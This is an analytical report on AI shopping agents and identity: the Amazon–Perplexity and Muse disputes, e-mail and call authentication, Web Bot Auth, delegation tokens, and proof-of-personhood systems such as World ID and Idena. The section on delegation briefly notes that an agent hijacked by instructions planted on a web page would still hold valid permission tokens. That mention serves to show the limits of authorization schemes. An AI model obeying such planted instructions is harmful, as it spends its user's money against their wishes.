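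Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies on contract law and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. The August ruling depended on what those servers do and don't do, so the accusation could be very important if Amazon proves it. There has been no trial, and the court decided in August only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far.

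### Passwords, public pages and whose computer

Two earlier Ninth Circuit rulings seemed to conflict. Power Ventures ran a service that combined a person's social networks in one place, and it caused promotional messages to be sent through Facebook. Its users had willingly shared their passwords, but in 2016 the court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access, and that the company violated the CFAA by continuing after it received a letter telling it to stop, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In the other case, hiQ Labs collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and the court ruled in 2022 that scraping pages open to everyone was not access "without authorization".

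| Case | Where the software worked | Whose computer contacted the site | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook v. Power Ventures | Users' accounts | Power Ventures' (the court assumed this) | Violation after Facebook withdrew permission |
| hiQ v. LinkedIn | Public pages | hiQ's | Scraping public pages was not unauthorised |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Customers' accounts | The customer's | Violation unlikely, because Perplexity did not access the site |

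Perplexity's conduct looks much more like Power Ventures' than hiQ's, because it operated behind a login, with the customer's consent, after the site had told it to stop. It was saved because its browser ran on the customer's computer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns developers that the result might be different if their own servers contact the site.

Muse has such a design. It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so Meta's computers presumably contact the shop. Two agents could run the same errand, but the August ruling would clearly benefit only the maker of the one running on the user's machine. This distinction follows from the wording of the CFAA but has little to do with what shops or their customers care about. It also gives developers a reason to run agents on users' machines, where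 sites find them hardest to recognise.

The judges limited their decision to the facts before them. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing the site. The question may become pressing as agents work for longer without instructions, because it is harder to call an agent the customer's tool when the customer isn't supervising it.

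### What Amazon can still do

In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The hiQ case shows that such terms can be enforced. After hiQ's success on the CFAA, the district court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended in a judgment for LinkedIn, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

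Contracts are awkward to use against agents, though, because the people who have agreed to a shop's terms are its customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself isn't liable. He worries that people could incur serious liability by visiting sites without first researching whether they may, but he also sees why the law should support site owners who have clearly refused access. Amazon is unlikely to sue shoppers for buying things. Closing their accounts would be cheaper and would frighten them more, especially those who pay for a membership, but Amazon would lose them as customers.

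Technical blocking is simpler, and the ruling does not forbid it. Amazon began to block Muse on 20 September, after Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Constantin reports that users saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". TechSpot says Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

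Amazon argues that a company that offers to shop for customers at other businesses should do so openly and accept it if a business refuses, as it says food-delivery apps do with restaurants. It complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta says Muse can use a password from secure storage without seeing it.

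Perplexity compared its Assistant to a browser that fills in the customer's address at checkout. It also suggested that Amazon objected to the Assistant because "AI agents don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Amazon made about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, so it would have a reason to keep agents out even if they were secure, though its security concerns may still be valid.

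Amazon's request that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than its claim to a right to block them. A shop that knows an agent placed an order can more easily investigate a mistaken purchase or a stolen card. But Amazon uses identification to decide which agents to block, and Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have made this possible. Companies have a strong reason not to identify their agents as long as doing so gets the agents banned. If Amazon promised to admit identified agents that met published conditions, refusing to identify them would be much harder to defend.

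Few other shops are as well placed as Amazon to block agents. A shop that does so needs the buyers it turns away to come back and order by hand. Many of Amazon's customers probably would, since they already have an account and perhaps a paid membership, but a small shop's customers might let the agent buy elsewhere. Walmart, Amazon's largest competitor, works with ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). If Muse users who see Amazon's message start buying from Walmart instead, Amazon will lose more revenue by keeping the block.

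## Authenticating senders: from e-mail to agents

Amazon wants AI agents to identify themselves, but any program can put any name in a request. E-mail began with the same weakness. Senders could put any address in the "From" line, and spammers and swindlers often used somebody else's. Between about 2003 and 2012, engineers added three checks that tie a message to an internet domain.

### One e-mail, three checks

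Suppose the television shop e-mails a customer to confirm a refund. The message shows refunds@shop.example as its sender, but a mailing company delivers it, using a return address at mailer.example that the customer never sees.

The customer's mail service first applies SPF (Sender Policy Framework). It looks up the network addresses that mailer.example allows to send its mail, and finds the delivering machine's address among them. This shows only that mailer.example approved the machine. A scammer could pass SPF with their own domain and still put the shop's address in the From line.

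DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature. The shop signs the body and some of the headers with a private key and publishes the matching public key in the domain name system, the internet's directory of domains. A valid signature shows that someone with the shop's private key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. But the signing domain doesn't have to match the From line. The signature also doesn't limit who may receive the message, so a spammer who obtains one signed copy can send it to millions of people.

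DMARC adds the missing check that the domain in the From line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The shop also publishes a policy, in which it asks mail services to deliver, set aside or reject messages that fail.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's refund notice | Passes for mailer.example | Passes for shop.example | Passes |
| The same notice, forwarded automatically from the customer's old address | Fails | Passes | Passes |
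| A genuine message from the shop to a discussion list that adds a footer | Passes for the list's domain | Fails | Fails |
| A forgery from crook.example that shows the shop's address | Passes for crook.example | Passes for crook.example | Fails |
| A scam sent openly from shop-refunds.example | Passes | Passes | Passes |

DMARC catches the forgery, but also the honest message to the discussion list. In April 2014 Yahoo and then AOL, both facing waves of forged mail, asked other services to reject any mail using their addresses that failed DMARC. People with Yahoo addresses could no longer post reliably to many discussion lists, and list software had to start replacing the author's address with the list's own. DMARC doesn't stop the scam, because the scammer controls shop-refunds.example.

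### Why spammers passed, and why it still helped

Spammers adopted authentication early. In 2004 the security company CipherTrust found that more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF. Nearly two decades later, Cloudflare reported that 89 per cent of the unwanted messages it detected passed at least one of the three checks.

Authentication helped because it let mail services keep a separate record for each domain. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages a day in a bank's name and 1,000 are genuine. Without authentication, the bank's name is a sign of fraud, but with it the service can reject the 9,000 forgeries and base the bank's record on the genuine messages. Gmail began doing this for PayPal and eBay in 2008, rejecting any message in their names that lacked a valid signature.

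A record also makes misbehavior expensive. A new domain costs about $10. If a mail service blocks it after 20,000 spam messages, the spammer pays $500 per million messages for domains alone, while the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign took in less than $8 per million. Spammers can avoid this cost by breaking into accounts and domains that already have good records, and their spam then passes authentication as the real owner's mail.

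### The bulk-sender rules

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo made authentication a condition of reliable delivery for bulk senders. Google counts anyone who sends about 5,000 messages or more a day to personal Gmail accounts as a bulk sender, while Yahoo sets no number. Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Google recommends staying below 0.1 per cent. In May 2025 Microsoft began requiring the same three checks from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer addresses, such as those at Outlook.com and Hotmail.

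Google said that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 per cent. If both figures compare the same periods, about 143 billion were still arriving each year. EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services, found that the share of 1.8 million leading domains with a valid DMARC record rose from about 27 per cent in 2023 to 48 per cent in 2025. Many of those records specify no action against messages that fail authentication, which is enough to meet Google's requirements.

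The rules clearly changed how senders behaved, but there is much less evidence that they reduced spam. Kaspersky put spam at 45.6 per cent of e-mail in 2023 and 47.3 per cent in 2024. These figures reflect Kaspersky's customers, not Gmail's, but the share should have fallen everywhere if the rules had made spam unprofitable.

### Big mailboxes and small servers

A few companies could impose these rules because they run so many of the world's mailboxes. The researcher Benjamin Mako Hill, who ran his own mail server to keep his correspondence private, calculated in 2014 that Google had about half of his personal e-mail because his friends used Gmail. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (2021) traced which companies handle mail for large numbers of domains and found that a handful had a dominant and growing share.

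Authentication probably wasn't the main cause, since Gmail also offered free storage and a good spam filter. But tracking senders' reputations favours large senders as well as large receivers. Someone who runs a private server may send only 20 messages a week to Gmail users, so one mistaken complaint produces a complaint rate of 5 per cent. A company that sends 5,000 can receive 14 complaints and stay under Google's limit. That limit formally applies only to bulk senders, but the same arithmetic affects any system that learns from complaints.

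Carlos Fenollosa, a Spanish engineer, stopped running his own e-mail server in 2022 after 23 years. He wrote that he had set up authentication correctly, but the large services still sent his messages to spam folders or discarded them, partly because they distrusted whole blocks of neighbouring network addresses. Other people who run their own servers report little trouble, so his experience may not be typical. But it shows that large services can reject mail from a sender who passes every published test, and that they don't have to explain why.

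### Signed phone calls

American telephone companies tried something similar with a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which large carriers had to adopt by June 2021. The caller's phone company signs a statement of the calling number, the number dialled and the time, and the recipient's company checks the signature. The signer also grades the call. An A means the signer knows the customer and knows they may use the number, a B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network.

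Many calls lose their signatures because they cross older equipment that can't carry them. TransNexus, which sells software for the system, found that roughly four in ten calls arrived signed in 2024. In the system's first months, it found that calls graded B were more likely to be robocalls than unsigned calls were. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received about 46 billion robocalls in 2020 and 53 billion in 2024, though these totals include reminders that people want.

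A call graded A can still display a false number. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The calls displayed the number of a local Democrat who had nothing to do with them, and a company called Lingo Telecom had graded them A. The FCC made Lingo pay $1 million for failing to check. The signature didn't protect the voters, but it identified a company that could be punished for vouching for the calls.

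Lingo also earned money from the calls it vouched for. The maker of an AI agent would be in the same position if it vouched for its own subscribers.

### How a bot signs a request

Web Bot Auth applies the idea behind DKIM to web requests. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web traffic from 2024. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

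1. The operator of an agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on a domain it controls, such as agent.example.
3. For each request, the agent's software signs a short text that includes the domain of the site it is visiting, the address of the directory, and the times when the signature was made and will expire. It sends the signature along with the request.
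4. The site, or a security company in front of it, fetches the directory and uses the public key to check the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.

The site can then log, limit, admit or block everything signed by agent.example, even if the agent changes its network address. An impostor can use the name agent.example but can't produce its signature.

But an impostor who intercepts a signed request can reuse it. The minimum signature covers the site's domain but not the page or any data the agent submits, so it would work for other requests to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). Operators can also narrow the signature to a single page. If somebody steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching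 public key from its directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies.

Meunier and Major write that a valid signature shows nothing about who runs an agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can abandon its domain and start again with a new one, as spammers do. A missing signature proves nothing either, because neither people's browsers nor most bots sign requests. Signing can help honest operators prove who they are, but a site still needs another way to deal with everyone else.

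Signing also suits some agents better than others. An agent that runs in its maker's cloud can keep its private key there. But if a company put the same private key in a browser that millions of people install, someone would soon extract it. The company would have to give each copy its own key, which could be used to track the copy's owner, or have the browser request each signature from the company's servers.

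### Adoption by late 2026

Companies began using the system before it was a standard. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and added it to its programme for verified bots that July. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) approved a working group in October, and on 1 September 2026 the group adopted a draft by Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google. The group's schedule, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, had called for finished specifications in April.

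Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's service for hosting agents sign their requests, and that Shopify and Vercel support the system. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, three weeks after Amazon blocked Muse and complained that it didn't identify itself. Few of Muse's requests carried a signature by the end of the month, according to Rijo, who relies on findings by the security company DataDome.

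Nobody has yet shown that signing gets an agent into more sites or reduces abuse. The large companies' participation mainly shows that signing is easy enough to try.

### Whom an agent acts for

If Meta's Muse signs a request to a shop, the shop learns that Meta sent it but not which of Muse's millions of users wanted it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a problem of intermediaries hiding the user from the site. If one user is abusive, the shop must either tolerate the abuse or block every Muse user.

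*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a partial remedy: a hashed user ID, which is a code that stands for one user. A site can use it to act against that user's account without affecting the agent's other users. This works only if the agent's maker assigns the codes honestly and doesn't let a banned user return with a new one. A code that stayed the same on every site would also let sites combine their records of a person's shopping.

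Even when a shop knows which user an agent represents, it may not know what that user has allowed the agent to do. This is the problem of delegation, in which a person authorizes an agent to act in their name within stated limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the system behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. The agent would carry three signed tokens, which identify the user, identify the agent, and list what the user has allowed the agent to do. For the television refund, the third token might authorize the agent to claim up to $300 from this shop before Friday. The shop could check the signature, the amount and the date without calling the customer.

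*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for particular instances of an AI system, such as the copy of an agent working for one customer. The identifier could link to information about who developed the system, what tests it had passed and what incidents it had been involved in. A shop that had a bad experience could then report the instance responsible. The developer would have to keep the information accurate, but has a reason to leave out embarrassing incidents.

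Limits on money and time are easy to write into a token. A request like "Buy a television my mother will like" is harder to write in, and a model that translates it into formal permissions can get it wrong. An agent that has followed instructions planted on a web page would also still hold valid tokens, so a $300 limit would cap the damage but not prevent it.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) therefore advises organisations to check an agent's signature and permission, and also to limit the action itself with spending caps, a fresh confirmation before anything unusual, a receipt and a way to undo mistakes. These limits also work on agents that never identify themselves, but they take up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save the customer.

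### The card networks' version

Card companies have a strong reason to settle these questions, because someone must pay when an agent buys the wrong thing. In October 2025 Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents sign their requests to shops, as bots do under Web Bot Auth. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same foundation, and the company has also drafted a format for recording what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign an "intent mandate" stating what they want and a "cart mandate" covering the particular purchase.

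These records could settle many disputes. If the user signed for one television and the agent bought two, the records would show it. But a user who approves a cart without reading it has signed for whatever the agent put there. As de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, the records don't show that the signed cart matched what the user had asked for, and they exist only where a shop has adopted the system.

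### What shops tell an agent

A shop's website may admit an agent and still not give it enough information to buy anything. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that about a fifth of 555 merchants' home pages were unreadable to two openly identified programs. They also tested what an agent could learn once it had access, using one task for each of four large merchants: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service. Each task specified a product, a maximum total price and a condition about refunds.

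Three of the four sites blocked the identified programs from the pages with the offers. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person's approval at each step, could read all three sites but couldn't confirm that any of the offers met its conditions. The airline, for instance, promised on one page that customers could cancel within 24 hours without penalty, but said on another that it would not refund part of the fare. The resort didn't say whether tax was extra, but its cancellation terms were clear enough for an agent to reject the offer.

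The same difficulty appeared in an automated check of 330 merchants, nearly all of them retailers. The program that fetched plain pages could establish the full price at only 18. At 137 others, the missing item was tax. The figure of 18 is probably too low, because a later audit confirmed only 57 per cent of the failures it sampled from the checks of prices, delivery and returns. Signatures can't fix the problem, because an agent that can prove its user's $500 limit still needs the television's full price.

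None of the four merchants offered a signed statement of its terms before purchase, either. If the agent and the merchant later disagreed about what terms the page had shown, the agent would have only its own record.

The benchmark has serious limits. An AI assistant helped write the scoring rules for the four detailed assessments and then applied them, and the company behind the work has a commercial interest in assessing merchants. The researchers sent no disguised program for comparison, so they can't tell whether the sites refused identified bots or bots in general. None of their programs signed its requests, and repeating the test with signatures would be an easy way to find out whether Web Bot Auth improves access.

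### Who keeps the list

Supporters of signed requests expect them to make agents accountable, because a site that can recognise an operator can reward good conduct and complain about bad conduct. They also expect small operators to benefit, because under the draft anyone with a domain can publish a key without buying a block of network addresses or making an agreement with each site.

The working group met on 4 November 2025, less than two weeks after the IETF approved its charter. So many people questioned the purpose of the work that the chairs dropped the planned presentations of the proposals, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot that *Consumer Reports* might use to see what prices shops offer anonymous shoppers. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could block it or show it a better price. Gillmor also feared that large companies would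 get a fast lane while everyone else kept trying to evade detection. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good substitute for judging behaviour. Mark Nottingham, who had set out the original reasons for the work, acknowledged that accumulated reputations could concentrate power among a few bots.

The history of e-mail supports the critics' fear more strongly than the draft's open design counters it. SPF, DKIM and DMARC are also open to everyone, but large mail services gained power by keeping records of senders' reputations and deciding how to use them. The working group's charter leaves reputation out, so somebody else will have to keep those records for agents. Cloudflare is well placed to do so because its network is large, and agent operators already apply to it for recognition, using a form described in its *The age of agents*. In de Valois-Franklin and colleagues' census, 119 sites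 challenged or refused at least one program. The researchers could identify the security service at 91 of those sites, and a single service accounted for 61.

Gmail loses almost nothing when it misfiles a stranger's message, but a shop loses a sale when its security company blocks a customer's agent. Shops therefore have a reason to ask for looser settings or switch security companies. But a blocked agent doesn't leave an abandoned basket, so shops may not know they are losing sales.

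*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to limit the power of whoever keeps the list. A bot would register with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that its operator is a real company or charge $100. The bot could then prove to any site that the anchor had approved it, without revealing which approved bot it was. The site could still limit how many requests each bot made. In July 2026 the working group gave this proposal and the signature draft 40 minutes each, according to an agenda from the IETF (2026).

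Anonymity would stop a site from singling out a competitor's or critic's agent, but it would also stop the site from blocking an agent that misbehaved. An operator willing to register ten times could get ten times the allowance. Anonymity also wouldn't fully solve Gillmor's problem, since a shop could still show one price to approved bots and another to people. Somebody would also have to run the anchors. Rescorla and Barnes note that the system is simplest for bots if there are only a few anchors, but then an operator rejected by all of them would have nowhere else to apply.

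## Proof of personhood: one person, one credential

An operator who registers ten bots gets ten allowances, and a fan with ten accounts can buy ten times as many concert tickets as the seller intended. Both are Sybil attacks, which proof of personhood is meant to prevent by limiting how many accounts each person can hold. To enforce the limit, the service has to check whether it has already counted a person, but it doesn't need their name.

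### Why somebody has to check

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that strangers on a large network can't reliably show that they are separate individuals unless they all trust some authority to vouch for them. He considered two ways of doing without such an authority.

A network could set newcomers a task that uses a computer's resources, such as solving a puzzle. But if the slowest phone it wants to admit needs a minute for the puzzle, a server 1,000 times as fast can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and pass as 1,000 people. If newcomers can solve their puzzles at different times, even the slow phone can add another identity every minute. Existing members could instead vouch for new ones. But if a newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, an attacker with five identities can admit as many more as they like.

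These methods work only if everyone has nearly equal resources, the whole network tests everyone at the same moment, and each identity needs more people to vouch for it than there are attackers. Douceur thought no large network could meet these conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he didn't explain how an authority should make sure nobody gets two identities, and that in practice this takes manual or in-person checks.

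### Gatherings, friends, papers and irises

| Method | What somebody checks | How one person gets several credentials | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gatherings | That a body is in one place | Paying people to attend, or bribing an organiser | People who are ill, at work or far away |
| Vouching networks | That members know the person | Joining through separate circles of friends | People who know no members |
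| Government documents | That a passport or tax number is genuine and unused | Stolen or forged papers, or a second nationality | About 850 million people without official ID |
| Biometrics | That a scan matches nobody already enrolled | Fooling the scanner, or buying other people's credentials | People who can't or won't give a scan, or live far from a scanner |

In *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed that groups around the world hold parties on the same day each year. No one would be asked their name, and everyone who came would get a certificate and a hand stamp that took a few days to wear off. The certificate would allow its holder one account at each participating website until the next year's party. Ford and Strauss expected the cost to be similar to that of an election, typically $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries. They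 left open whether anyone could stop a rich organisation from paying people to attend and hand over their certificates.

Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, moved the gathering online. Every one to three weeks, all its members had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. New members also needed an invitation (*Who Watches the Watchmen?*, 2020). This came close to meeting Douceur's conditions, because people differ much less in how many puzzles they can solve than computers do in speed. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) estimates that even an exceptional person could keep up only two or three accounts. But that limit depends on software being unable to solve the puzzles. Once an AI model can solve them, one operator can run a thousand copies of it in the same two minutes.

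In a vouching network such as BrightID, members record links to people they know, and software looks for clusters of accounts with few links to anyone else. Friends can confirm that a person exists, but they can't rule out a second account. Someone whose colleagues and chess club have never met might get one credential through each group.

Identity documents are convenient because a government has already done the work of telling people apart, but a website usually sees only a picture of the document. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap full identity packs undermine biometric security* reports that criminals can buy an ID scan with a matching selfie for about the price of a takeaway meal and use it repeatedly. A passport's chip is much harder to copy because the issuing government signs the data on it.

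Checking biometrics for duplicates requires more accuracy than unlocking a phone, because the system must compare each newcomer with every member instead of with one stored record. A scanner that wrongly matches one pair of people in 100,000 is accurate enough for a phone, but in a system with 18 million members it would match a newcomer to about 180 strangers. Such a system needs a far lower error rate or several measurements from each person. India's national identity system, Aadhaar, takes ten fingerprints and both irises.

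### How a personhood credential works

The cryptographer Hal Finney described *Is-A-Person Credentials* (1993) on a mailing list before most people had e-mail. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, revived the idea as a defence against AI-run accounts. They come from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, and they don't endorse any particular system. In the design they sketch, a credential works like this:

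1. A person goes to an issuer, which might be a government or a company. The issuer checks that they are real and haven't had a credential from it before.
2. The person's phone creates a private key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone proves that it holds a private key matching some key on the list, without revealing which.
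4. The phone also combines the private key with the forum's name to produce a code. The forum stores the code, and refuses a second account to anyone who produces it again.
5. The credential expires after a while, or the issuer checks that the original holder still has it.

A shop would get a different code from the same phone, because the shop's name is different. Even if the forum, the shop and the issuer pool their records, they can't tell from the codes that they are dealing with the same person.

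The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, you have a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You then say whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't see a difference would have to guess, and would be right half the time in one round but only about once in a million attempts over 20 rounds. Your friend is eventually convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

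The phone does something similar with arithmetic that only the holder of a listed key could get right. It takes its "random" questions from a hash of what it has already committed to, so it can't choose easy ones and doesn't need 20 rounds of conversation. The proof also covers the code in step 4, which stops someone from making up a new code for every account.

The cryptography hides only the credential, so the forum and the shop can still link the two accounts if they see the same network address or browser fingerprint.

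### What it costs to rent a person

A person can still let somebody else use their credential. If a credential rents for r and the renter can commit n abusive acts before the service blocks it, each act costs r/n.

Credentials for World ID, which relies on iris scans, sold for as little as $30 in May 2023, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). If a forum blocks the account after 100 posts, each post costs 30 cents. A pill seller who earned the Storm botnet's $7.86 per million messages would have to send about 3.8 million from the account to recover the $30. But a ticket reseller who makes $50 on a single sale would still keep $20, and the expense would be negligible for a romance scammer.

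The privacy protections make each act cheaper for someone renting a credential. Because services can't compare codes, a credential banned from one forum still works on others. If the renter can use it on m services, each act costs r/(m × n). With 50 forums and 100 posts on each, the cost per post falls from 30 cents to 0.6 cents.

Adler and colleagues expect that a limit of one credential per person would keep the price of a credential high, because supply would be small and sellers would lose their own access. Losing access matters to someone who needs the credential every day, but someone who has never wanted an account on an American forum gives up nothing by renting theirs out.

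Idena provides the best evidence on this, because its payments are public. Members earned tokens for each session they passed, with a median value of $14. The designers had tried to prevent account sales by locking up a fifth of the earnings. A seller could withdraw the locked money after a sale, which would destroy the account, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers. Operators got around this by keeping the keys themselves and paying people to attend the sessions and solve the puzzles. One operator told Idena in December 2020 that he had found more than 500 people willing to do it. Another, in Indonesia, had more than 1,400 paid accounts.

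Idena's puzzles had kept bots out, but the network still failed to give each person one vote. By May 2022, Ohlhaver and colleagues found, 23 operators controlled at least 40 per cent of the accounts, and 3 of these controlled about 19 per cent. Some may have been running honest pools for members who understood the arrangement, since the payment records look the same either way. But the concentration itself is hard to dispute, and one of the paper's authors, a founder of Idena, had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

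Nobody knows what most operators paid. The median wage in Indonesia was about 72 cents an hour, so a worker earning that would have made 18 cents in the roughly 15 minutes a session took. If an operator paid 18 cents in rent and got 100 acts before a block, each act would cost 0.18 cents, about the same as a CAPTCHA answer.

The World ID trade had a similar geography. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* describes buyers in China, where the project didn't operate, paying people in Cambodia and Kenya. World said the main problem was the sale of verified IDs. Its phone app now compares the user's face with the record made at enrolment, which should stop a buyer who has only the login. This does less to prevent renting, because the original holder can show their face whenever a check is required, just as Idena's members turned up for their puzzles.

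### World ID in late 2026

World, formerly Worldcoin, was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, people join by installing a cryptocurrency wallet, finding an Orb (a scanner about the size of a football), and letting it photograph their irises. The project has attracted many people with its own token.

PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reports the foundation's July figures of more than 18 million verified people, about one in 450 worldwide, and more than 475 million proofs. Recruitment seems to have been slow, since an executive had cited the same number of people in April, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication but some aren’t buying it*. The executive cited only 150 million uses, so either existing members tripled their total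 use in three months or the two figures count different things.

World has turned to businesses, announcing on 18 October that Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and VanEck, were adopting its technology. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that verified people on a Zoom call will have a blue badge showing that they are human and who they claim to be. The firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. This is a sensible use, since a bank can lose millions to a faked video of its finance director. But it isn't anonymous proof of personhood, because a colleague on a call needs to know which human is speaking.

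Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* lists nine places where regulators have investigated or banned World, including Brazil, Germany, Hong Kong, Kenya and Spain. In January 2025, Brazil's data-protection authority stopped World from paying people for scans, saying that money could distort their consent. Biometric Update reported that in October the Philippine privacy commission ordered World's developer, Tools for Humanity, to stop all data processing there, and that the company said it would appeal. Some countries have since lifted their restrictions.

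### What delegation does to "a human is here"

The October package for banks also includes AgentKit, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). AgentKit lets a verified person delegate their proof to an AI agent, so a site that receives the proof can't assume the person is present.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Iris scan at enrolment | A real person enrolled, and had not enrolled before |
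| Face check on the phone | The same person is holding the phone now |
| Ordinary proof to a website | Somebody has access to an enrolled person's credential |
| Delegated proof from an agent | Somebody with that access authorised the agent at some point |

Only the face check comes close to showing that a human is present. Even without official delegation, a person could use their credential to open an account and then hand the account to an agent. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a dating site that forbids this would have to rely on behavioural clues, such as activity at all hours.

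Delegated proofs are still useful for rationing something scarce. If a shop offers 500 discounted televisions, one per person, a reseller with 10,000 agents and one credential can buy only one, the same as a customer who sends a single agent. A working CAPTCHA would block both the reseller's agents and the customer's.

Proofs of personhood don't help when many people each send a small amount of unwanted mail. If a million users' agents each send a few sales messages a day, every message can be tied to a verified person and still be unwanted. A service could lower the limit per person, but it would have to decide how much unsolicited mail one honest person may send.

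A credential also gives a service some power over an agent's owner. If the agent misbehaves, the service can suspend the owner, and the suspension still applies if they open a new account. Signed requests identify only the agent's operator. But suspension is a weak remedy for a shop that has lost $2,000, because the shop would need the owner's name to recover the money.

### South Korea's real-name rule, 2007 to 2012

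South Korea tried a cruder form of verification on a national scale. From July 2007 the government required the largest websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment, usually by checking their name against their resident registration number. Commenters could still post under a nickname. In 2009 the government extended the rule to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day.

The measured benefit was small. The Korea Communications Commission found that malicious comments fell from 13.9 per cent of the total in 2007 to 13.0 per cent in 2008. Daegon Cho and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did find a significant overall fall in abusive language, but the rule may also have discouraged harmless comments. On one discussion board studied by researchers at Seoul National University, the number of network addresses posting fell from 2,585 to 737. None of these comparisons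 can fully separate the rule's effects from those of other changes in the same years. Some people also moved to foreign sites. Google switched off comments and uploads on the Korean version of YouTube in 2009 to avoid complying.

In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of 50 million people. The stolen data included names, telephone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. Korean sites had collected registration numbers before 2007, so the rule wasn't the only cause of the danger, but it gave large sites a legal reason to continue.

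The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had declined, and held that the rule restricted free speech too much. It also noted that people without a registration number, such as foreigners, had trouble commenting.

We can learn more from the experiment about how people treat each other online than about bots. Most of the abuse came from real people, and having to prove they were real didn't make them much politer. The rule was not designed to limit each person to one account, so its failure doesn't show that such a limit would fail against automated accounts.

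### Privacy and exclusion

Supporters of personhood credentials can answer the objection from the Korean breach, because a forum that accepts a credential never receives a name or number that hackers could steal. The issuer is harder to protect. It must keep some data from a person's first enrolment to recognise a second, and someone whose iris data is stolen can't replace their iris as they would a password. World says it encrypts its records so that the company can't read them, and that outsiders can audit its software. These measures would greatly reduce the harm from a theft, though few members can check them for themselves.

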